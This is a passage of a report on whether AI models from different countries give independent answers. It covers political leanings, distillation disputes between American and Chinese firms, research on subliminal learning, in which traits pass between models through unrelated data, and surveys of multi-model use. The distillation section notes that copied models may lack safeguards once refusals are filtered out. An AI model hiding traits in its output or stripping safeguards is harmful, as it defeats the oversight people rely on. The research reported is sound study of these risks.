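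On this reading, pretraining gives models from every country a similar leaning that depends on the language of the question, and post-training adds a preference that differs by company. Comparing models would help mainly with the company-specific preference. None of these experiments used moral questions, so they cannot explain why Chinese models give American-style answers to moral surveys.

### What the two governments ask for

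China's *Interim Measures* of 2023 require generative AI services to uphold the core socialist values. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. The stated aims of the measures are to promote the healthy development of generative AI and to protect national security, the public interest and people's legal rights.

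These rules give companies a strong reason to decide, before launch, how their models will answer political questions. According to the China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, Chinese AI benchmarks include questions based on the Communist Party's political red lines. A company that trains its model to do well on these benchmarks will teach it the party's position as well as when to refuse.

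The 2025 American order on federal purchases has a different stated aim, to make AI more reliable. According to the order, models become less accurate when developers build ideological agendas into them, and the main example it gives is diversity, equity and inclusion. Companies that sell models to federal agencies must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

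The order covers only federal purchases, but it could affect ordinary users if companies sell the same model to everyone. American companies competing for federal contracts would then have a reason to converge on one administration's idea of neutrality.

Chinese models refuse to answer more often than foreign ones on subjects the Chinese government censors, which suggests that China's rules set them apart there. On other subjects, models from companies under the same government can differ a great deal. In Bladon and Bent's test, the four Chinese chat models scored from −0.72 to +2.91, a wider range than that of the three Western models.

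### Training on rivals' answers

One company's model can also pick up leanings from another's through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, and of using the answers to improve their own models (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). OpenAI made a similar accusation against Moonshot in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

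The American government went further the same month. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), three security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six Chinese companies and called distillation the core of their development strategy. They added that the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns.

China's commerce ministry called the charges groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The ministry had said in July that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Chen and Li also objected that the agencies had published no evidence.

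The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 months before Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models. This discrepancy does not disprove the broader charge, which several American companies make independently, though all compete with the companies they accuse. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures do not measure how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

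If the accusations are right, Chinese models may have absorbed some of their outlook from American ones. The skills that the agencies say were copied are mostly technical, such as programming and mathematics, but they also include creative writing, customer-service dialogue and question answering. Essays and advice contain assumptions about what is polite, fair or reasonable. A student model trained on millions of examples could learn those assumptions along with the skills. This might account for part of the American lean in moral surveys, though nobody has tested it.

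Distillation may not copy some traits. Anthropic expects illicitly distilled models to lack Claude's safeguards, and developers can easily leave refusals out of the data they collect. A general tone or moral assumption would be much harder to filter out, because it may be present in every answer.

In the recipe-translation test by Gorovaia and colleagues, GPT-5's choices resembled those of the Chinese models, which may be a sign of shared training. Distillation from GPT models could produce that pattern, but so could similar web text, and the researchers could not isolate a cause.

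Distillation from Chinese models can carry a lean in the other direction. Bespoke Labs, a California company, trained Bespoke-Stratos-32B on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. When the China Media Project asked the model about Taiwan, its answer recommended keeping an open mind and then described the island as an integral part of China, in English as well as Chinese. Distillation may not be the only cause, because Bespoke started from Alibaba's Qwen, which could also have been the source of that claim.

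The exchange may slow. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. If other American companies achieve the same, Chinese developers will have to rely more on their own data, and the two countries' models could become more independent. That would help users who compare models, though that is not Anthropic's aim.

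### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A developer who trains a model on a rival model's output to copy its skills may also copy its opinions, even if the developer keeps only data on neutral subjects, such as mathematics. Cloud and colleagues found this effect and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. The lists did not mention cats, but a student model trained on them sometimes began to name cats as its favourite animal.

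Cloud and colleagues attribute this to the two models starting with the same weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how a model behaves. Giving the teacher a preference for cats shifts its weights slightly, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. When an identical model is trained to imitate those numbers, its own weights shift in roughly the same direction, so it develops the preference too. The same adjustments may not have that effect in a model with different starting weights, and the researchers found no transfer between models that started from different weights.

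Later experiments suggest that a shared starting point makes a large difference but is not necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, repeated the number experiment thousands of times with small models. They counted a run as a success if the student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any student in a comparison group did.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Typical increase in successful runs |
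|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

The increase is the percentage-point rise in the probability that the student names the animal. All rows are for the Pythia family of models except the last, which pairs Pythia with another family, OLMo.

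Other results are weaker still. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the original claims, but the strength of the effect varied with new traits and tasks, and one model showed almost no effect.

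Claude and DeepSeek do not share a base model, so hidden signals in code or mathematics are unlikely to carry much of Claude's outlook into DeepSeek. Ordinary prose is a more plausible route. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through text that researchers had filtered to remove any mention of those preferences.

Hidden transfer is a greater concern among models that share an ancestor. The many models built on Qwen, for instance, could pass traits to one another through data that looks harmless. Tang and colleagues also found that transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the probabilities the teacher gave to each possible next word, rather than from finished text. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can see all those probabilities, whereas companies that sell access to a closed model usually reveal few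 or none. All these experiments concern simple preferences, mostly for animals, in fairly small models, so they are only a rough guide to political or moral outlook.

### How much of the lean survives retraining

Anyone can modify an open-weight model, so users abroad can try to remove a Chinese model's politics while keeping its abilities. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes several groups that have retrained or edited DeepSeek's R1 to answer political questions it used to refuse, with little loss of ability. Removing the slant from its answers has proved harder.

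The best-known attempt is Perplexity's *R1 1776*, a version of R1 that the American search company describes as unbiased and free of Communist Party censorship. According to The Decoder, Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and collected 40,000 user questions that had triggered censored answers. It trained the model on better answers and tested it on more than 1,000 examples in several languages.

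The China Media Project tested the free version soon after its release and found a real improvement in English, but most answers in Chinese had hardly changed. The model's answers included claims that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China "since ancient times" and that the government had done an excellent job in Xinjiang. The group published examples but no counts, so its test cannot show how common such answers were. The group also found no sign that Nvidia had retrained R1 before offering it to business customers.

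Ko's more systematic study compares two compressed models, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, with "uncensored" versions whose weights volunteers had edited to stop them refusing. The original Qwen refused 23 of 27 requests about the events of 1989, and the edited one refused none. Ko also had the models judge 16 pairs of opposing statements about Taiwan's status, and scored each model from −1 (always sided with Beijing) to +1 (always sided with Taiwan's government).

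| Model | Traditional Chinese | Simplified Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Nvidia, edited | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, edited | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, edited and given instructions | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

Editing Qwen therefore did more than remove refusals, but the edited model still fell well short of the unedited Nvidia model in traditional Chinese and English. It still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic in all three versions of the question, with probabilities from 0.77 to 0.98. It also used the Chinese government's names for the events of 1989 without attributing them to the government. Editing left the gap between scripts almost unchanged in the Nvidia model and slightly wider in Qwen, as would be expected if the gap came from the text the models learned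 from and not from training to refuse.

Some of this depends on wording. When Ko replaced "Taiwan" with "the Republic of China (Taiwan)", the probability that the edited Qwen would call it part of the People's Republic fell from 0.80 to 0.09 in English, but only from 0.98 to 0.80 in simplified Chinese. Ko has a political stake in the subject and chose the new wording, but the inherited statements had already shown the same gap between scripts.

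The last row of the table shows the effect of a four-sentence instruction stating that the user is in Taiwan, that Taiwan is a sovereign state and that Beijing's claims are not facts. This shifted the model's answers much further than editing its weights had. Ko cautions that the instruction supplied the answers to the test, and that an instruction stating the opposite would presumably work just as well. A company that runs an open-weight model can therefore override the model's lean in either direction with a short instruction.

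## Measurements of how often models make the same mistakes

Developers in different countries train models on some of the same web pages and on one another's outputs, so their models probably share many mistakes. Researchers test this by giving several models the same questions and comparing the wrong answers. Models get the same questions wrong much more often than we would expect from simple chance, and the most accurate models tend to make the most similar errors. How strongly this shows that the models' errors are not independent depends on how we define chance.

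### How researchers count shared mistakes

Most tests use multiple-choice questions with known answers. Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so their overall agreement is a poor measure of how often they make the same mistakes. Researchers count how often two models choose the same wrong answer on the questions both get wrong. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked a wrong answer at random would choose the same one a third of the time.

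Another measure, error correlation, depends only on which questions each model gets wrong, not on which wrong answers it gives. Suppose two models each get 30 percent of questions wrong. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 9 percent of questions. If both are wrong on 18 percent, the correlation is (0.18 − 0.09)/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.43. It would be 1 if they failed on exactly the same questions. The formula for the effective number of sources uses this correlation.

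### Evidence from hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses models' answers from two public leaderboards. Stanford's Helm covers mostly large companies' models, and Hugging Face's covers open-weight models, including many that volunteers have modified.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer by chance | Same wrong answer observed |
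|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

The observed figures are averages over all pairs of models, counting only questions that both got wrong. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than expected by chance.

On Helm, sharing a developer raised the rate by only 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. The regression implies that two models of average accuracy give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, while two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate do so 74 percent of the time. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer added about 7 points and sharing an architecture about 8, compared with 5 points for the same increase in accuracy. Kim and colleagues did not consider the developer's country.

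Models from different companies can behave so similarly that consulting a second one adds almost no information. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

Kim and colleagues also describe *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), in which Goel and others measured similarity differently. Their measure corrects for accuracy and uses the probability a model gives each option, as well as its final choice. Like Kim and colleagues, they found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

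However, some of this similarity may come from the tests. A highly accurate model misses few questions, and those may have an especially tempting wrong option or an incorrect official answer. If the official answer is wrong, every model that gives the right one will appear to make the same error.

### A simulated job market

Kim and colleagues also asked what happens to job applicants when employers use different models that make similar mistakes. They had 20 models rate 60 real CVs against 30 job descriptions. In one simulation, up to 20 firms recruited for the same kind of job, and each interviewed its top quarter of applicants.

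If 20 firms each interviewed a random quarter of applicants, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 percent, of applicants would get no interview. If all the firms used the same language model, 75 percent would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Using different models therefore left out far fewer people than using the same model would have, but far more than independent rankings would have. Firms that all used models from one company, or each company's latest model, excluded somewhat more people than firms that chose at random.

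Random rankings are a questionable baseline, however, because twenty perfect recruiters would also agree with one another and reject the same 75 percent of applicants. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some applicants may suit none of the jobs.

They also simulated a market in which each firm could hire only one person. Firms hired the best candidates when they used the latest models, even though these models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models, because the gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found work did best when all firms used one model, because they tended to receive several offers and could choose among them.

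### Forecasts and the people who might copy them

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting website Metaculus. Each model estimated the probability of a yes, and its error was that probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Leaving out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made almost no difference.

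Spiro concludes that asking all three models is only marginally more informative than asking one. The correlation between their errors is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because every model's error on a question is measured against the same outcome. Suppose half the questions resolve yes, and two forecasters each toss their own coin to choose between 40 and 60 percent. Their forecasts are independent, yet their errors correlate at 0.25/0.26, or 0.96, because the outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts has a variance of only 0.01. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors correlated at 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier research, but does not calculate a human figure for the questions the models answered.

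All three models overestimated the chance of yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared error. No combination of the three would remove that bias. But models also differ in useful ways. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), with a limit of five forecasts, dividing them among four models worked best. Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy but was the hardest to replace, because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others'.

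Spiro then looked for signs that human forecasters had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the crowd's forecast at the start of that month with its forecast three months later. The crowd had moved towards the models, but also towards the truth. After he adjusted for this, the crowd had moved about 0.2 points towards the models for every 10 points of difference between their forecasts, which was not statistically significant.

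The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured, and could easily have missed a real one. The models Spiro tested came out well after the launch, so forecasters in early 2023 could not have consulted them. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, and their combined forecasts were much more accurate than any of the models', which gives them less reason than most people to defer to a chatbot.

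Another of Spiro's tests suggests that models may have learned some of their errors from human writing. On questions resolved before ChatGPT's release, the crowd's and the models' errors varied by topic in much the same way, with a correlation of 0.87. On later questions the resemblance disappeared. But each correlation is based on just five topics, and neither is statistically significant.

### Open-ended answers

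A request such as "suggest a name for my shop" has no wrong answer, so researchers measure how varied the replies are. According to Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Jiang and others found in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that models gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, even across companies. They also found that models were poor judges of answers on which human raters disagreed. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' responses to creative tasks were much more like one another than people's were.

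The similarity persists in newer models. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models from more than a dozen companies to pick a word, four times each. Twenty-seven of the models answered "serendipity" at least once, and the word made up 41 percent of all answers. When he asked for a tree, 94 percent of the answers were "oak". In other languages the models settled on different words, such as the word for "sun" in Russian and Spanish, so changing the language may have brought more variety than changing the company would.

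A favourite word is harmless, but people also ask chatbots for arguments, policies and ways to resolve a quarrel. If every model starts with the same few suggestions, competition between companies will do little to widen the choice.

*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) bears more directly on values than the forecasts do. It compares models' estimates of what matters in the cultures of nine countries with the views of people who live there. The errors of Gemini, GPT and Claude correlated at about 0.97. As with the forecasts, subtracting the same human ratings from every model's estimates can inflate this figure. All three models are American, so the result does not show whether a Chinese or European model would make different errors.

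### Whether hard questions explain the pattern

Nikhil Garg, a co-author of *Correlated Errors*, later co-wrote the most serious criticism of such measurements, *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026). The paper argues that whether models agree too much depends on the baseline the researcher chooses, which is the amount of agreement expected from independent models, and on which models and questions the researcher includes.

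Suppose two models each answer 70 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly. A baseline that ignores difficulty predicts that they will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58 percent of questions. But suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard, and each model gets 90 percent of the easy ones and 50 percent of the hard ones right, with independent errors within each half. The models then agree on 82 percent of the easy questions and 50 percent of the hard ones, or 66 percent overall. That is 8 points more than the baseline predicts, and their errors correlate at 0.19 across all the questions. A baseline that accounts for difficulty also predicts 66 percent, so by that measure the models don't agree more than expected.

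But researchers usually have to infer difficulty from the models' own answers. Suppose they add an equal number of models with the opposite pattern, which get 50 percent of the "easy" questions right and 90 percent of the "hard" ones. Every question now looks equally difficult when averaged over all the models. The baseline returns to 58 percent, and the original pair again appears to agree 8 points too often, even though neither of those two models has changed.

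Jo and colleagues found both effects in real data. When they included question difficulty in the baseline, most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and some pairs went from strongly positive to slightly negative. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models looked independent, although they presumably share much of their training. The correlation reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. With only similar models to compare, they had counted shared failures as evidence that the questions were hard.

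Jo and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain away any pattern of agreement. Researchers therefore have to decide in advance what the baseline should account for, and check whether the result holds under other reasonable choices. On HELM, Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the models are independent or too similar for the test to work. On Hugging Face, models clustered by contributor and model family rather than by the subjects they were good at. The researchers conclude that some real monoculture exists there.

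Another weakness of the one-in-three baseline is that models favour certain answer positions. Two models that both choose option C when unsure will often give the same answer without sharing any belief. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) therefore rejects this baseline and estimates how often wrong answers would match by chance by shuffling each model's actual wrong answers among the questions.

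One answer to Jo and colleagues is to measure difficulty without using the models under test. Kohli did this with 1,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. Nine models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and the most common human label counted as correct. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average. Kohli then shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people had disagreed to a similar extent. This preserved the effect of difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, but removed any other connection between the models' errors, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

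How hard people find the questions therefore explains little of the correlation, although a question can be easy for people and hard for every model. Some of the "errors" are also debatable, since on the 51 questions that all nine models got wrong, an average of 35 percent of people had chosen the models' answer. If the models' errors were independent, the expected number of such questions would be less than one.

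Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked newer models to pick the better of two responses. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92 percent of the time on average, and their errors correlated at 0.56. Hossain and colleagues also tested three Gemini models and estimated each question's difficulty from the answers of older, smaller models. Adjusting for difficulty left the average correlation among the six leading models almost unchanged on one dataset and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. But on the first dataset, the smaller models' errors had a correlation of only 0.07 with the leading models' errors, so they are a poor guide to which questions are hard for the leading models.

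Models may make the same mistake because the question is hard or because they learned the same falsehood. The cause matters little to someone deciding how far to trust three chatbots that agree, but it affects whether models from more countries would help. A new developer's model, trained on different data, could correct a shared falsehood but might still fail on a question that is hard for every model.

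### Pairs from the same country and from different countries

No one seems to have published a direct comparison of same-country and cross-country pairs of models. We can make a rough one from Kohli's figures, because the panel had six American models, two Chinese and one French. Kohli published how the panel's effective number changed when each model was left out, and we can use this to calculate each model's average correlation with the other eight. It was about 0.44 for both DeepSeek and Mistral, and 0.35 for Alibaba's Qwen.

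Kohli gives the correlation between DeepSeek and Mistral as 0.56, the third highest of any pair. Qwen's correlations with those two are missing from the published text, but they must lie between the lowest correlation in the panel, 0.16, and 0.56. This leaves the following ranges:

| Pair | Average error correlation |
|---|---|
| Two American models | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| An American and a foreign model | 0.36 to 0.45 |

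The average correlation between foreign and American models was somewhere between 0.03 lower and 0.11 higher than the average among American models, depending on missing figures that affect both averages. In this panel, choosing a foreign model added little or no independence.

Smaller comparisons have mostly had similar results. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), the errors of a Google model and an Alibaba model were more alike than those of two Alibaba models of different sizes. In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues (2025) gave 500 everyday calculations to four American models and DeepSeek. Correlations between models in which calculations they got right ranged from about 0.40 to 0.65, although the models often made different kinds of mistake.

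Fukui (2026), in *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, asked three American models and DeepSeek 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of them. Given their individual error rates, we would expect only about five shared errors if the errors were independent and the questions equally hard. In 75 of the 172 cases, the models answered that a script is used for religion when, according to Fukui's database, it is not. Fukui concedes that experts could reasonably disagree about that label, but excluding those cases still leaves 97 shared errors. In most of these, the models also credited a script with a feature it lacks, which would fit stereotypes common in the text that all four learned from.

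Chinese slang is an exception. *CIBuzzBench* (2026) tested models on choosing an English equivalent for Chinese internet expressions. When the three American models were wrong, they most often chose a phrase with a similar use but a different meaning or tone. DeepSeek and Qwen more often chose a literal translation. Someone who consulted one model from each country might therefore notice an error that two American models would share.

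None of these tests covers subjects that a government restricts. The political audits show that American and Chinese models often fail on different questions about Chinese politics, so their errors on that subject are probably less correlated. So a foreign model may be good for checking an answer about Tiananmen but poor for checking one about the history of writing.

### How many independent sources three models are worth

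Suppose a user consults an American, a Chinese and a French model with equal accuracy and an error correlation of 0.39 between each pair, as in Kohli's panel. The effective number of independent sources is 3/(1 + 2 × 0.39), or about 1.7. With the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured among newer American models, it falls to about 1.4. A hundred models with a correlation of 0.39 would be equivalent to about 2.5 independent ones.

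These figures assume that correlations from tests of language and judgement also apply to what the user wants to know. They have no clear meaning for moral questions without an agreed answer. The result also depends on the measure used. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models were worth about two independent votes when each answer was either right or wrong, but between 4.2 and 6.5 people when it measured how many different ways the models departed from human opinion.

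A higher effective number does not guarantee better answers. Hossain and colleagues raised it from 1.9 to 3.8 by adding five small models to the six leading ones. The mixed group's majority answer was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the majority answer of GPT, Claude and Grok. The small models were more independent partly because they made many mistakes of their own.

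Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is right. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, it was right 91 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for the majority answer when at least one model disagreed. But if the models had made their mistakes independently, a unanimous answer would have been wrong about once in 5,000 cases instead of once in eleven.

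Disagreement can be more valuable to a user who can check the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. The majority answer was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. But at least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, so a user who looked up the law whenever the models disagreed could have corrected most of the majority's mistakes.

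## Surveys and traffic data on who uses more than one model

Disagreement between models helps only users who see both answers. Many people use more than one chatbot, at least occasionally, but few Americans use one from another country. Hardly anyone has measured how often people ask two models the same question and compare the answers.

### How many people use more than one chatbot

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 American adults for Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that 49 percent use chatbots. ChatGPT had the most users, at 44 percent of adults, followed by Gemini at 24 percent and Microsoft's Copilot at 17 percent. If everyone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini is among the 49 percent, at least 44 + 24 − 49 = 19 percent of adults use both, or about four in ten chatbot users. This minimum could be off by a few points, because Pew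 asked only half the sample about Gemini.

Pew asked whether people "ever" use each chatbot, so its figures include occasional users. In a March survey of 2,021 American adults for the research group Epoch AI, Ipsos (2026) asked which AI services people had used in the past week. Half had used at least one, and these users named about 1.7 services on average. A third of these users had used AI on only one day that week.

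Records of phone use give lower figures. In *GenAI Chatbots* (2026), the app-data company Apptopia counted Americans as users of a chatbot app only if they opened it at least five times in a month. By that standard, 86 percent of users used one chatbot app in the second quarter of 2026, 11 percent used two and 3 percent used three or more. Earlier in the year, Apptopia (2026) had counted anyone who opened an app even once. In *State of Consumer AI 2025*, a report for the investment firm a16z, Moore and Moore (2025) looked at how many of ChatGPT's weekly users visited another big provider.

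Surveys of enthusiasts give much higher figures. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) recruited chatbot users mainly through Reddit and professional networks. *LLMartini* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing models' answers, surveyed a group in which 72 percent used language models more than five times a day.

| Source | People counted | What counts as use | Share with two or more |
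|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Moore | ChatGPT's weekly users | Visiting another big provider | Under 10% for most of 2025 |
| Apptopia, strict count | American app users | Opening an app five times a month | 14% |
| Apptopia, loose count | App users | Opening an app once | About 20% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | American chatbot users | Ever using both ChatGPT and Gemini | At least 39% (calculated) |
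| Awan and colleagues | Enthusiasts in 37 countries | Any use in six months | 82% |
| *LLMartini* | Mostly heavy users | Using models concurrently | 93% |

The estimates vary widely, mainly because the sources count different people and set different thresholds. Among Americans in general, regular use of a second chatbot is uncommon, but occasional use is not. Occasional use could be enough for triangulation. Someone who consults a second model only before an election would not meet Apptopia's stricter standard, but would still have a second answer before voting.

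Averages can also overstate how common it is to use more than one chatbot. *Who's Actually Using Chatbots in 2026?* (Kaye, 2026) reports a survey, conducted for the AI company Inflection, of 1,000 Americans who had used a chatbot in the past week. On average, they had regularly used 4.2 chatbots at some time and used 1.8 at least once a day. Kaye sees this as a sign of a healthy ecosystem, but the median number in daily use was one, so people who used several a day raised the average. The survey's list of chatbots also included Apple's Siri, which 45 percent of respondents had used regularly.

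The share of people who use more than one chatbot probably rose during 2025. The trade site Aigazine reported that the share of ChatGPT's visitors who also used Gemini rose from about 9 to 23 percent. Between 40 and 50 percent of Gemini's visitors also used ChatGPT. Mordi, writing for the same site, reported that roughly 68 percent of ChatGPT's visitors used no other chatbot site. Few people use all the leading models. According to the marketing agency Salience, the web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that 494 million people use ChatGPT and 86 million use Claude, but only 29 million use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. That is about a third of Claude's users and 6 percent of ChatGPT's.

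Surveys miss some people who use more than one model, because many read a second model's answers without thinking of themselves as its users. Pew found that 60 percent of American adults read AI summaries at the top of search results, though only 24 percent said they use Gemini, which writes Google's summaries. Surveys also pick up false claims of use. Kaye included an imaginary "barcode-based household multimedia system" in the survey to catch careless respondents, and 64 people claimed to have used it.

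Traffic data have different gaps. Search Engine Journal points out that Similarweb's tracker of chatbot websites leaves out assistants built into other products and requests that other companies' software sends to a model. Apptopia's figures cover mobile apps, so they miss a second chatbot that someone uses only on a work computer. Neither source shows whether a person who used two chatbots asked them the same question.

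### How many people use a model from another country

All seven chatbots on Pew's list come from American companies. The other four are Meta AI, Grok, Claude and Character.ai. Pew did not ask about DeepSeek, Mistral or any other foreign chatbot, and offered no "other" option. An American who used all seven would still have used models from only one country. Someone who uses both ChatGPT and Copilot may be using models from only one developer, since Copilot has long relied heavily on OpenAI's models.

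Ipsos found that 1 percent of American adults had used DeepSeek in the past week and another 2 percent had used an unlisted service. Even if all the unlisted services were foreign, only about 3 percent of adults, or 6 percent of that week's AI users, would have used a chatbot they knew to be foreign.

American use of Chinese AI apps shows little sign of growth. Salience cites a Similarweb estimate that DeepSeek's American app users fell by 23 percent between June 2025 and May 2026, while ChatGPT's rose by 87 percent. Moonshot's Kimi briefly overtook DeepSeek and Grok in daily downloads in the summer of 2026, but Apptopia found in September that Kimi's numbers had "dwindled back to irrelevance".

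Enthusiasts use foreign models far more than other people do. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 24.5 percent of respondents had used DeepSeek in the previous six months and 12.7 percent had used Mistral. These figures are higher than Ipsos's 1 percent partly because they cover a longer period, and more than a third of the respondents lived in South Asia. People who discuss AI on Reddit are also more likely to hear about a Chinese model, and DeepSeek's users rated word of mouth as their most important reason for adopting it.

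People outside the United States commonly use a foreign model, but they may not commonly use models from two foreign countries. A French or Korean person who uses ChatGPT already depends on an American company, and Gemini and Claude come from companies under the same government. *One Is Not Enough* (Pyo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ten people in their twenties in South Korea who regularly used at least two models. Only one of them listed a chatbot from outside the United States, Samsung's Gauss.

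The broadest international evidence comes from *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, an analysis of web traffic in 37 countries, including India, Brazil and France, by a team at the OECD. The team counted only visitors to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, reasoning that people who use other chatbot sites almost always use one of these too. Most people in these countries who visit DeepSeek's or Mistral's website can therefore compare its model with an American one they also use. The analysis does not show how many such people there are.

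DeepSeek received 3.7 percent of visits to chatbot websites worldwide in January, according to Search Engine Journal. Its share may be larger on phones. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* cites an estimate by the app-data company Sensor Tower that ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini together accounted for nearly 90 percent of the time people spent in AI assistant apps in early 2026. Since few Americans use DeepSeek, much of its use must be elsewhere, perhaps in countries where American models are also common. But the estimate does not break down use by country or show how many people use both DeepSeek and an American model.

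None of these sources measures how many people in China use more than one model. The OECD team's 37 countries do not include China, and estimates based on Apple's and Google's app stores miss most Android users there, who get their apps from Chinese stores. The lack of data on how many people in China consult a foreign model is a large gap in the evidence, because they have the most to gain from one on subjects that Chinese models suppress.

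### Why people switch

People often choose a second model because it suits a particular task. One participant in the study by Pyo and colleagues planned an essay with ChatGPT and polished its style with Claude. Other participants used a fast model for simple requests and a slower one for difficult work. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, users rated Claude highest for technical tasks and ChatGPT highest for learning and communication. People who divide work this way use several models without comparing their answers to the same question.

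People who use more than one model do not always use each for a different task. In a consumer survey by PYMNTS, a commercial publisher, 70 percent used ChatGPT for learning and self-improvement and 60 percent used Gemini. If both figures refer to the same group of people, at least 30 percent used both for that purpose, and some of them may have compared answers.

Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25 percent, and about 20 percent said they would switch to a competitor. Nearly all of DeepSeek's users had the free version, so an American can consult a Chinese model without paying.

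For many people, the second model is the one that came with their phone or software. Google makes both Android and Gemini, and PYMNTS found that 73 percent of AI users with Android phones used Gemini, compared with 49 percent of those with iPhones. In the Ipsos survey, 47 percent of Gemini's users had seen its answers in ordinary Google search results, and 55 percent of Meta AI's users had used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook or Messenger. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) notes that Google's automatic summaries have kept spreading, while use of its AI Mode, which people have to select, has levelled off.

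Employers and schools make some of these choices too. Ten percent of American adults had a Copilot subscription that their employer or school paid for, twice the share who paid for one themselves. Outside China, American companies supply most phone software, office programs and social networks, so defaults tend to add a second American model rather than one from another country.

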